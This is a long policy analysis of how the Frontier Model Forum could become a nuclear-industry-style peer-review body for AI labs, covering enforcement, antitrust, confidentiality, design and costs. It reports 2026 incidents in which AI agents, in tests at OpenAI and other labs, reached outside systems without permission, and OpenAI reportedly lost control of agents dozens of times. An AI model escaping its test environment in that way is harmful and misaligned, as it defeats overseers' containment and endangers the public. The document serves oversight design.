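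John Austin resigned as president of Philadelphia Electric Company on 3 February 1988, after INPO's criticism had become public, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a campaign group. James Everett was still chief executive when he signed the company's *Plan for Restart of Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station* (1988) that month. By September, Joseph Paquette was chief executive, according to a letter from the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania (1988). Peach Bottom did not restart until 1989.

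INPO probably helped bring about these changes, though the company was losing money on two idle reactors and had other reasons to replace its leaders. The order of events suggests that INPO's private pressure was fairly weak until the NRC closed the plant. INPO then used its knowledge of the company to demand more than the NRC might have settled for.

### Davis-Besse and the problem nobody acted on

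Davis-Besse, whose corroded reactor head was the subject of a 2002 INPO report, is a harder case for supporters of peer review. Chief executives could still compare ratings, NEIL still received reports and the NRC could still close plants, but none of this helped while the corrosion went undetected.

For years staff had seen warning signs: boric acid on and around the reactor head, and filters that kept clogging with rust. In August 2001 the NRC asked plants of this type about cracks in the nozzles that pass through the head, and wanted the most vulnerable plants inspected by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, asked for more time. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant but let it run until mid-February. In March workers found a cavity through the head's thick steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold in the coolant.

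The NRC's inspector general later concluded that concern about the cost to FirstEnergy had strongly influenced the delay. A regulator with the power to close a plant may therefore hesitate to use it when the evidence is incomplete and closing the plant would cost its owner a lot. INPO's visits did not make up for the NRC's hesitation.

An AI review body could make the same mistake by adopting penalties that are impressive only on paper. A penalty for ignoring findings would have made no difference when OpenAI missed the warnings of May and June 2026, unless a reviewer had first issued a finding based on them.

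### Possible pressure on the labs

#### Chief executives

The Forum could copy the annual meeting fairly easily. With only six members, every chief executive could read every report, and none could go unnoticed. But the Forum's current directors are mostly policy staff, so the chief executives would have to attend in person.

Peer pressure among member labs would be real but unreliable. Labs might enjoy a rival's bad grade, since they could use its weak security to win over a bank or recruit an engineer. The pressure would work best on companies that already want the others' respect. Mark Zuckerberg, given his views on industry-wide coordination, might ignore it.

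#### Insurers

No mutual insurer covers the frontier labs against catastrophes, and Trout doubts that one will appear because no American law requires labs to buy such cover. An ordinary commercial insurer could ask for a review before selling a policy, but a rich lab could go without one. Insurance can therefore do little today to make review findings binding. It could do much more if governments required cover and only a few insurers offered it, which is roughly the arrangement that gives NEIL its influence.

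#### Cloud providers and large customers

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out the computing power that other developers depend on. A cloud provider could require in its contract that a lab have a current review, and suspend the lab's largest computing jobs if it refused. Few other penalties available to the industry would hurt a lab more. But Google and Meta have their own data centres, so the threat would not work on every member. The three providers also earn money from renting computing power to the labs, invest in some of those labs and sell competing models, so they would be reluctant to use this power. Using it together would also be legally dangerous.

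Customers could apply pressure more simply. Businesses already ask software suppliers for SOC 2 reports, in which an independent accountant examines the supplier's security controls, and a bank or government department could ask for an AI lab's review in the same way. Each customer would decide for itself whether to buy, and a lab that ignored a finding could lose the sale. This seems the most realistic private means of enforcement, but customers mostly care about the product they buy. They may show little interest in how a lab isolates an experimental model they will never use.

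#### Regulators

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, require a developer to reduce risks, restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. These are serious powers over a company that sells in Europe, but they are less useful against a dangerous internal test in California, where there may be no product to withdraw.

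American states have smaller fines but can also sue. California's frontier AI law caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which a large lab could easily pay. But in November 2026, the state sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from those the state considers risky, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

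California's suit against OpenAI is notable because the state benefits so much from the industry. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. A court order could eventually be as strong as one from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but it would take much longer, and no court has yet tested the state's allegations.

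None of these authorities is constantly present at the labs, as the NRC is at nuclear plants, or can withdraw a lab's licence to operate. They also do not appear to treat a Forum peer review as evidence. A lab that ignored a review's findings would have the same legal obligations as before, although a regulator that learned of the findings might ask the lab difficult questions.

### How far one lab's accident threatens the others

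The utilities accepted INPO partly because Three Mile Island had endangered all of them. A utility could run its plant well and still lose money because of another company's accident. Within weeks of the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC made other plants with reactors from the same manufacturer shut down for changes. One of them, Oconee, belonged to Duke Power, the company of INPO's first chairman, William Lee. The NRC also stopped issuing new operating licences for a time.

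The incidents of 2026 have created a weaker version of this. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating several AI labs for possible harm to consumers, and the news came a day after the White House accord (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). Models from several companies have reached outside systems without permission, so an investigator who starts with one lab has an obvious reason to question the others about the same problem.

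But no authority closed Google's or Anthropic's test environments because OpenAI's had failed. California sued OpenAI alone. An OpenAI spokesperson complained to the Associated Press that the state was singling the company out over a problem that every major lab had identified. If he is right about the problem, a judge who accepts that careless testing is a public nuisance would give California an argument against the other labs too.

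For now, an accident at one lab would hurt the others' reputations much more than their legal position. That gives each lab some interest in the others' safety, though a rival's accident may also bring it customers. A nuclear utility had a stronger interest in 1979, because the regulator that oversaw Three Mile Island could also close the utility's own plant.

### The legal risk of punishing a rival

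Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A group boycott is one such agreement, in which competitors jointly cut off a rival or keep it from suppliers or customers it needs.

Suppose the Forum's reviewers find that one member isolates its dangerous tests badly, the member refuses to change, and the other five vote to suspend it. The five sell competing products, so if the company loses a contract because of the suspension, it could accuse them of using safety to get rid of a competitor, even if they are right about the danger. A successful antitrust plaintiff can recover three times its losses.

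American courts have judged several safety bodies and industry associations on similar facts:

- In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a manufacturer said that the American Gas Association had refused to approve its gas burner, using tests that were not objective and that its competitors influenced. Gas companies then refused to supply gas for the burner. The Supreme Court let the manufacturer's case go ahead.
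- In *Silver* (1963), the New York Stock Exchange made its members cut their wire connections to a broker without telling him why or giving him a hearing. The Court ruled against the exchange, even though federal law expected it to police its members.
- In *Hydrolevel* (1982), an engineer who worked for a manufacturer of boiler safety devices also helped run a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. He arranged for the society to issue a letter that cast doubt on a competitor's device. The Court held the society itself liable.

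*Hydrolevel* should particularly worry anyone who wants to borrow reviewers from rival labs. The society let people with a commercial interest speak in its name, though it had not set out to harm the competitor. A review institute would be doing much the same if it let a visiting engineer write the findings without close supervision.

But courts do not treat every expulsion as a boycott. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), a buying cooperative expelled a member without a hearing. The Supreme Court declined to rule the expulsion automatically illegal, because the member had not shown that the cooperative had market power or controlled something that competitors needed. Without such a showing, a court applies the "rule of reason" and weighs an agreement's actual harm to competition against its competitive benefits.

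A lab expelled from the Forum today would lose access to some workshops and a confidential mailing list, so a boycott claim would probably be weak. If insurers, cloud providers or regulators began to rely on membership, expulsion would become a serious penalty, but the expelled lab would also have a much stronger claim. INPO had less of this problem because utilities were rarely rivals and the NRC held the power to close a plant.

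An agreement among competitors can violate antitrust law even if it is sincerely meant to protect safety. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned competitive bidding and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978 because the antitrust laws do not let competitors decide that competition itself is too dangerous. An unnamed expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites this case to argue that agencies may not be allowed to weigh a gain in safety against a loss of competition.

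The Forum would be safer under antitrust law if its reviewers criticised a practice and left the business decision to the lab. Telling a lab to fix the isolation before running a test again is a technical finding, but telling it to delay a model until March comes close to competitors agreeing on when a rival may sell its product. A fair procedure would also help, with written standards, notice of the complaint, a chance to answer it and an appeal to people who do not work for a competitor.

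The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 gives bodies that write standards some protection from antitrust suits. Courts must apply the rule of reason to their standards work, and if a body has notified the Justice Department and the FTC, a plaintiff can recover only actual losses rather than triple that amount. The law also covers checking whether someone meets a standard, which could include a review.

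To qualify for the law's protection, a body must be open, balance different interests, follow due process and allow appeals. A Forum run by six developers would probably have to change to meet those conditions. Even then, the law would protect the Forum but not the participating companies, which have the most money to lose.

### The dispute over a waiver

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on the leading labs to jointly slow their progress, and recognised that antitrust law might be an obstacle. He did not think the government had to join the discussions, but he wanted it to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

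Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, replied a few days later at Georgetown University that he was "deeply suspicious" of calls for an AI antitrust exemption. He said this was his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He worried that new regulations and an antitrust exemption together could protect AI companies from new competitors. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, saw no need for a waiver to talk about safety, which OpenAI had been working on with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

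Sam Altman likewise wrote in a post that OpenAI did not "need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" to start providing assurance about safety (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*).

Lehane and Amodei may disagree less than it appears, since Lehane was defending talks about safety while Amodei wanted to coordinate the pace of development. *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a lawyers' guide from Mondaq, says the law treats these differently. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats if they avoided matters such as prices, output and strategic plans. Labs can probably share model vulnerabilities and incident reports on the same basis. Discussing release dates, investment in training or the speed of innovation is riskier.

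Checking who can stop a dangerous test is fairly close to sharing a defence against hackers, but the reviewer may also learn what a rival's next model can do and when it will be ready. In July 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived an antitrust case against Atlantic City casinos that had allegedly fed private data into shared pricing software. According to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), each casino allegedly knew the others were doing the same. A review institute would not set prices, but it should still keep each lab's commercial plans out of the reports it sends to the others.

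Federal officials seem willing to help within existing antitrust law. Mondaq reports that Stanley Woodward, who leads the Justice Department's antitrust work, said any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". His department can also issue a business review letter telling a company whether it currently intends to challenge a particular plan. Most of the experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed an antitrust exemption but welcomed such guidance. A letter would suit peer review because the Forum could describe exactly what reviewers would see and what would happen to a member that ignored their findings.

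Senators tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). In October, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig 2026) reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. An exemption that broad is much more than a review programme needs, and tying the two together could make reviews harder to defend.

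Even a sympathetic Justice Department could not prevent private lawsuits. On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They claimed that the companies had illegally agreed to slow development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. According to Legal 500, their complaint relies on Amodei's public proposal and other executives' public support for it. Endorsing an essay is weak evidence of a binding agreement, and the suit may well fail. But a vote to penalise a member would be much clearer evidence of an agreement than posts on social media.

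### Whether a review could stay confidential

INPO marked its January 1988 letter about Peach Bottom "private and confidential". Philadelphia Electric sent it to the NRC less than three weeks later, and the NRC's copy carries a stamp from a Freedom of Information Act request. A promise between a utility and INPO cannot by itself keep a report secret once a government agency holds it.

A federal appeals court dealt with this problem in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992). INPO had been giving reports on significant events at nuclear plants to the NRC, on condition that the agency not publish them without INPO's consent. Critical Mass, a group that campaigned on nuclear safety, requested the reports under the Freedom of Information Act. The NRC refused, citing the Act's exemption for confidential commercial information.

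The court sided with the NRC. It held that an agency can withhold information it was given voluntarily if the provider would not customarily release it to the public. The court worried that INPO would otherwise stop sharing its reports. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court broadened the exception. It now covers commercial information that the owner actually keeps private, at least when the government has promised to keep it private too, and nobody has to prove that publication would cause substantial competitive harm.

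The Forum could therefore probably give a review to a federal agency without it being released to anyone who filed a public-records request. The Forum would need to keep the review private itself and get the agency's assurance of confidentiality before sharing it. States have their own public-records laws, so a review sent to a California agency would need separate protection.

*Critical Mass* gives a lab much less protection against an investigator or someone suing it. The case concerned what an agency must release to the public, not what a company must give to an agency or a court. The FTC can compel a lab to produce documents, and a state attorney general can subpoena them. A lab could not refuse just because it had promised the Forum to keep a report confidential. The investigator could also ask the Forum for its copy.

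California's case against OpenAI shows how useful such a report might be. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September 2026 and served a subpoena later that month. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accused OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring. A review of how OpenAI isolated and supervised its tests would address almost exactly that accusation.

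*California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) quotes the state's complaint, which says OpenAI had supplied only public material and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. The state also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about this. OpenAI replies that it has published a technical report and an independent one, and will keep sharing information with the state. If an outside review existed, the state would surely ask for it.

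Courts give companies' self-critical reviews little protection from disclosure in lawsuits. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), the federal appeals court that covers California refused to protect routine safety reviews carried out before an accident. California's own courts do not recognise a general privilege for self-critical analysis. A lab might hire lawyers to commission the review and claim that it was legal advice, but sharing the result with five competitors could defeat that claim. A judge can order the parties to keep a document confidential, which protects trade secrets but still lets the other side use the document in the case.

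This legal exposure would give findings some force. A lab that received a written warning about its test environment, did nothing and then let a model escape would struggle to convince a jury that nobody could have known. A lab's lawyers would probably insist on fixing the problem, even if the Forum could not penalize the lab. But they might also tell the reviewers to write as little as possible, or tell staff to be careful in interviews. INPO's evaluators rely on frank answers, and a review team that heard only prepared statements would learn very little.

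Congress has partly solved this problem in medicine. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects much of the analysis that hospitals send to patient-safety organisations, but not the original medical records. A similar law for AI could protect a reviewer's opinion of a lab's night shift but still allow subpoenas for records of the alerts the shift received and the decisions it made.

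## What the Forum would have to add, step by step

Trout saw the Forum as the possible "germ" of a system in which AI developers police one another, but thought it had "a very long way to go" to become like INPO. The Forum would need seven changes, most of which make little sense until the previous one is in place.

Two papers help with the design, although neither is about the Forum. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sets out options for checking whether a company follows its own policy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes audits of whole companies. Both assume independent outside reviewers, so some of their rules need changing for reviewers who work for a competitor.

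### An amended mandate

The Forum's mandates let it identify best practices and support standards, but not judge its members. It could probably change this by adding one sentence saying that it evaluates how members build, test and secure frontier models and tells them what to correct.

The board would have to agree, and each of its six directors works for a member. The number of votes an amendment needs is not public. Meta, whose chief executive opposes industry-wide coordination, is the most likely to object and could block the change if the rules require unanimity. The other members could try to persuade Meta by letting the Forum review only members that sign a separate contract.

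### A contract that lets reviewers in

Each company would have to sign its own contract, because a vote of the Forum's board cannot give visitors the right to enter OpenAI's offices. The contract would cover entry to the premises, private interviews with staff, and access to records.

Homewood and colleagues sort the sources a reviewer might use into four types. Structural sources include organisation charts and board minutes. Procedural sources include process documents and internal reports. Operational sources include staff interviews and observation of a task from start to finish. Technical sources range from system logs to model weights. An INPO-style review would rely mostly on procedural and operational sources, plus some logs. It would rarely need model weights or details of a model's architecture, so the labs could keep their most valuable secrets from one another.

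The Frontier Model Forum's membership criteria require evidence of safety processes but do not mention inspection. Some members have gone further outside the Forum. By May 2025 Anthropic had committed to commissioning external reviews of whether it follows its safety framework, and in 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators.

Security is a serious obstacle. Homewood and colleagues describe how an insider from Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a cloud security review and later used it to reach Capital One's banking data. Brundage and colleagues suggest that reviewers work on the company's premises or on monitored devices. They also cite the "clean teams" used in mergers, whose members see confidential material but stay out of decisions where it could create a conflict of interest. Under a similar rule, a borrowed engineer might have to stay off competing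 products for several months after a visit, which would make lending engineers much more expensive.

The contract should also say what happens if a lab withholds something. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. A lab that refused to show its alert logs would then receive an adverse finding. A member should have to finish any open review before leaving the Forum.

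### Written criteria

No sensible lab would promise to meet criteria it has not seen, but engineers have little reason to spend months writing criteria for reviews that may never happen. The contract could address this by setting out how the Forum will adopt criteria and promising that the first visits will carry no rating.

The Forum's technical reports supply some of the material, and Homewood and colleagues show how to turn such material into checks for a reviewer. They start with an objective, such as keeping the written argument for a model's safety accurate after release. They then list controls that a reviewer can mark yes or no, such as whether the company has assigned two people to monitor that argument. But their method checks a company against its own policy, and the Forum would need to hold every company to the same minimum standard.

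An outside standard might help. According to the American National Standards Institute's notice *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a committee the institute accredits is developing a risk-management framework for frontier AI. The committee has invited people from government, academia and civil society as well as industry, so competitors would not be writing the standard alone. The standard may not cover details such as who can stop a test at night, which the Forum could add.

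Any member could try to hold out for criteria it already meets. The Forum's staff should therefore write the drafts, and no single company should be able to veto them.

### Permanent and borrowed reviewers

The Forum's board would have to approve a permanent staff, and the managers who run research and security at the member firms would have to release good engineers. Getting the engineers may be harder, because a manager gains little from lending someone during a training run. The Forum's working groups already bring members' experts together, but only to discuss and write.

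Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company they audit and have everyone else on the team disclose theirs. Peer reviewers often have the opposite conflict, because they may own shares in a rival of the lab under review. The Forum could have its own employees lead every review and write every finding, and ask borrowed engineers narrow technical questions. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar role for people who have recently left an AI company.

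### A rating and a deadline for correction

The chief executives would have to accept a grade that their rivals could see. The Forum has never graded a member, and a lab could lose customers if its grade leaked, or the grade could appear in a lawsuit. The Forum could begin by giving findings without grades. INPO made visits for about three years before it began overall assessments in 1983.

Each finding needs a deadline from the beginning, because otherwise a lab can agree with every finding without fixing anything. A flaw that lets a model escape its test environment might need to be fixed before the next test, while a gap in training could wait 90 days.

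The report should also say how sure the reviewers are of their findings. Brundage and colleagues propose four "assurance levels". At the first level, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months on one system and largely trust what the company tells them. At the second, they spend months gathering direct evidence from several parts of the company. The third and fourth aim to detect deliberate deception and are not yet feasible. INPO-style visits would probably come closest to the second level, so a good rating would not mean that a lab was hiding nothing.

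### An escalation path with a named consequence

A finding that a lab refuses should go first to the lab's chief executive, then to its directors, and then to the other members' chief executives. The contract must specify what happens if these steps fail. The Forum has published no such procedure, not even a rule on expelling members.

Homewood and colleagues consider three responses to non-compliance: delaying nothing, delaying certain work until the company complies in key areas, and delaying that work until it complies in all areas. Even their most comprehensive approach uses only the second. The Forum could adopt that option by having each lab agree, before any review, to suspend the activity that a serious finding concerns. A lab with a leaky test environment would stop using it, but could still sell its existing models. The Forum would also declare that the lab's review had lapsed.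 Antitrust lawyers would need to examine both steps.

OpenAI may be open to something like this. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki wants developers to commit to common limits until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Sam Altman endorsed the idea. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it would apply. Reviewers might help judge whether a lab's monitoring was good enough for the lab to continue development.

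ARI would leave this step to the state. In its proposed framework, the government "alone imposes every binding consequence". Peach Bottom gives that view some support, since INPO's warnings had little effect until the NRC closed the plant. Compulsory insurance could also help if the insurer covered only labs in the review scheme. According to Trout, NEIL has a similar rule for utilities, which must belong to INPO to buy a policy.

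### A board that the reviewed firm cannot control

The Forum could set up a separate review board of five people, at least three of them from outside the industry and none from the reviewed firm. INPO's accrediting board, which has an outside majority, is a good precedent. If the Forum's own directors decided and only the reviewed firm's director were recused, the conflict of interest would be worse, because the remaining five directors would all work for the firm's competitors.

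The members would have to give up the power to overrule this board, and they might refuse. They could also weaken it by cutting its funding. Brundage and colleagues note that audit rules in other fields often treat a client that supplies 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees as a threat to the firm's independence. Six members paying equal dues would each supply almost 17%. Brundage and colleagues accept that frontier AI may need a higher threshold because there are so few companies. Fixing the dues for several years would help, because a lab could not then threaten to cut them over one bad report.

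This change comes last because the board's hardest job is deciding on penalties, but the members should settle it when they draft the contract. At that point no company knows which of them will appeal first, so they all have some reason to want a fair board.

### An illustrative costing

Suppose the Forum reviews each of its six members every two years, or three members a year. If 20 people spend six weeks on each review, the work takes 360 person-weeks a year, or about eight full-time staff working 46 weeks each. At $500,000 per person, including pay and overheads, they would cost about $3.9 million a year, more than the Forum's entire revenue in fiscal 2025.

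All these figures are assumptions. The table changes them one at a time.

| Assumption | Person-weeks a year | Full-time staff | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 360 | 8 | $3.9 million |
| Teams of 10 instead of 20 | 180 | 4 | $2.0 million |
| Eight firms instead of six | 480 | 10 | $5.2 million |
| $1 million per person | 360 | 8 | $7.8 million |
| A review every year | 720 | 16 | $7.8 million |
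| A review every quarter | 2,880 | 63 | $31.3 million |

The interval between reviews affects the total cost most, because its plausible range is much wider than that of the cost per person. Moving from one review every two years to one every quarter would multiply the cost by eight. Each lab would then be under review for 24 weeks a year, and the Forum would need about three teams working all the time. An embedded team would probably be simpler at that frequency.

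In the starting case, each review costs about $1.3 million. That is consistent with Brundage and colleagues, who estimate that an audit at their second assurance level might cost $1 million or more, but call the estimate very uncertain.

The eight full-time staff in the costing have enough working time for three reviews a year, but each review needs a team of 20, so the Forum would have to borrow 12 people for each visit. If members paid those people's salaries, each of the Forum's eight employees would spend only 18 weeks a year on reviews and have 28 left to check corrections and improve the criteria. The Forum would still spend $3.9 million, and its members would contribute another 216 person-weeks, worth about $2.3 million on the same assumptions. These figures exclude secure computers, lawyers and the Forum's present work.

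### How often to review a lab

A nuclear plant may have the same reactor for decades, so a finding about how its crews work can stay useful for years. But an AI lab may train and release several models between two visits, and Brundage and colleagues warn that some audit conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

They suggest examining slower-moving matters, such as governance, safety culture and incident response, once or twice a year, with extra reviews after major events and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. Homewood and colleagues also recommend a review every 12 months in both of their more ambitious approaches.

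Fixed visits let reviewers see ordinary work and compare one year with the next. But they also give staff time to tidy up, which Homewood and colleagues call "review-time behavior", and they can easily miss a short crisis. In 2026 about six weeks passed between OpenAI's first sightings of agents on the internet and the start of the period that METR investigated. A single visit at a random time in a two-year cycle would have had about a 6% chance of falling in those six weeks, compared with a little under 50% for quarterly visits.

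A review triggered by a training run could catch problems before a dangerous model exists. It needs a definition of which runs count, and labs have to declare those runs. Brundage and colleagues propose checking the declarations against records of how a company uses its computing power, but they consider this technically difficult and expect auditors to take claims about computing use on trust at the lower assurance levels. ARI's framework would have developers file quarterly reports on the automation of AI research and disclose material changes within four business days. The Forum could set a similar four-day deadline for declaring runs that cross an agreed threshold.

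Releases are easier to define and hard to hide. If the reviewers' presence makes staff behave unusually well, that is acceptable, because good behaviour matters most at a launch. But the lab will resist anything that might delay the launch, and the reviewers will be under pressure to finish. Reviews tied to releases would also miss models that the lab uses only internally.

An incident gives reviewers the clearest evidence of how a lab behaves under stress, but that evidence may come too late for people already harmed. Near misses, such as OpenAI's observations of May 2026, should therefore also count as events that can trigger a review. This depends on honest reporting, and a lab might report less if every report led to a visit. The Forum could reserve visits for cases in which an agent reached an outside system or staff overrode a serious alert.

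A mixed schedule seems best. Each member would have one full review a year and four smaller reviews, each taking five people two weeks, after particular events. Across all members, this would take 960 person-weeks a year, or about 21 full-time staff, and cost $10.4 million, or $1.7 million per member. That is a third of the cost of full quarterly reviews, and reviewers would spend more of their time on what has changed.

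### One imagined review

Lab X is a hypothetical member of a Forum that has made all seven changes. On 1 February the Forum gives Lab X four weeks' notice of its annual review. The notice names a lead reviewer from the permanent staff and 12 engineers from other members. Lab X objects to one of the engineers because she is building a directly competing product, and the Forum replaces her.

The team spends the first two weeks of March reading records of the last three tests Lab X ran with safeguards switched off. Before its two weeks at the lab, it writes down what it will check and what would count as a failure. One night during the visit, by arrangement with the head of security, a harmless program inside a test environment contacts a computer outside it. An alert appears at 1:10. The analyst on duty understands it immediately but has no authority to stop the test. She calls the research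 manager, who rings back at 6:30.

In April the lead reviewer presents three findings to the chief executive:

- The night analyst cannot stop a dangerous test. Lab X must correct this within 30 days.
- Nobody has tried to break out of the test environment since engineers rebuilt it in the autumn. Lab X has 60 days to arrange an attempt.
- The security team wrote a good report on the last near miss, but the people who run cyber tests never received it. Lab X has 90 days to fix this.

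Lab X gets ten working days to correct errors of fact. It shows that the manager rang back at 5:50, so the reviewer changes the time and keeps the finding. Lab X accepts the second and third findings but rejects the first, arguing that a tired analyst could halt an expensive test over a false alarm. The objection is fair, and after hearing it the review board narrows the finding. Analysts need only be able to pause tests run with safeguards switched off, for up to 12 hours, while they look for the manager.

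Lab X still refuses. The lead reviewer takes the matter to Lab X's chief executive and then its directors, and the other members' chief executives learn that the finding is unresolved. When the deadline passes, the contract requires Lab X to suspend the tests it runs with safeguards off, and the Forum declares the review lapsed. A bank that had asked for a current review wants an explanation.

Three weeks later Lab X agrees to the change, mainly because it cannot finish assessing its next model. It trains the analysts, and two reviewers return unannounced to repeat the exercise. The analyst pauses the test in four minutes. The Forum closes the finding and, without naming Lab X, asks every other member which of its staff can stop a test at night. Lab X has already corrected the other two problems.

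Lab X could easily keep testing and leave the Forum instead. The Forum might sue for breach of contract, but that would take months, and none of its staff could stop the test in the meantime. They could warn a regulator if the contract allowed it, but the regulator might not have the power to act either.

### Three routes to a review institute

The Forum could make all seven changes itself, hand its information-sharing to a new institute, or help outside auditors without judging anyone.

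| | Full conversion of the Forum | Separate institute that takes over sharing | Forum supplies criteria and reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has to change | All seven additions, at the Forum | The institute's founding terms contain the seven additions; members move their sharing agreement to it | Written criteria and an agreement on lending engineers |
| Who must agree | The Forum's board and every firm under review | The institute's founders and the parties to the sharing agreement | The lending firms, the auditors and the labs they visit |
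| Who judges a lab | The Forum's review board | The institute's review board | An outside auditor |
| Main weakness | Reluctant members already have seats on the board | A slow start and perhaps fewer members | The Forum cannot make a lab admit an auditor or act on a finding |

Full conversion would keep the staff, the sharing agreement and the six memberships together, as long as nobody left. But it would require the most from companies that joined for something much less demanding. It could also damage the information sharing that already works, because a lab may be less willing to tell the Forum about a weakness if the Forum will later evaluate the lab. INPO has managed both to share information and to evaluate its members, though they knew about the evaluations from the start.

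A separate institute could admit only companies that accept reviews. If it took over information sharing from the Forum, its reviewers could check whether each lab had acted on the last warning, which nobody does now. The Forum could continue with research and technical papers. Each party to the sharing agreement would probably have to consent to the move, and a member that stayed outside the institute might stop receiving warnings. SAFA is a possible home, though its planners have not committed to visiting labs.

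The third route needs the fewest signatures and could start soonest. If the Forum lent five engineers for two weeks to each of six audits a year, it would contribute 60 person-weeks of work, worth about $650,000. The auditor would make the judgement, and an auditor that worked for several labs could also compare them. The arrangement would bind a lab only as far as its contract with the auditor or the law required.

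*Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models while they are in use, gives some reason to prefer the second or third route. It rates industry self-regulation with no independent certifier as the weakest of the four arrangements it compares, but notes that independent auditors or accredited laboratories could raise the rating. A converted Forum could gain the same advantage through a review board with an outside majority, but it would first have to persuade its members to let that board make the final decisions.
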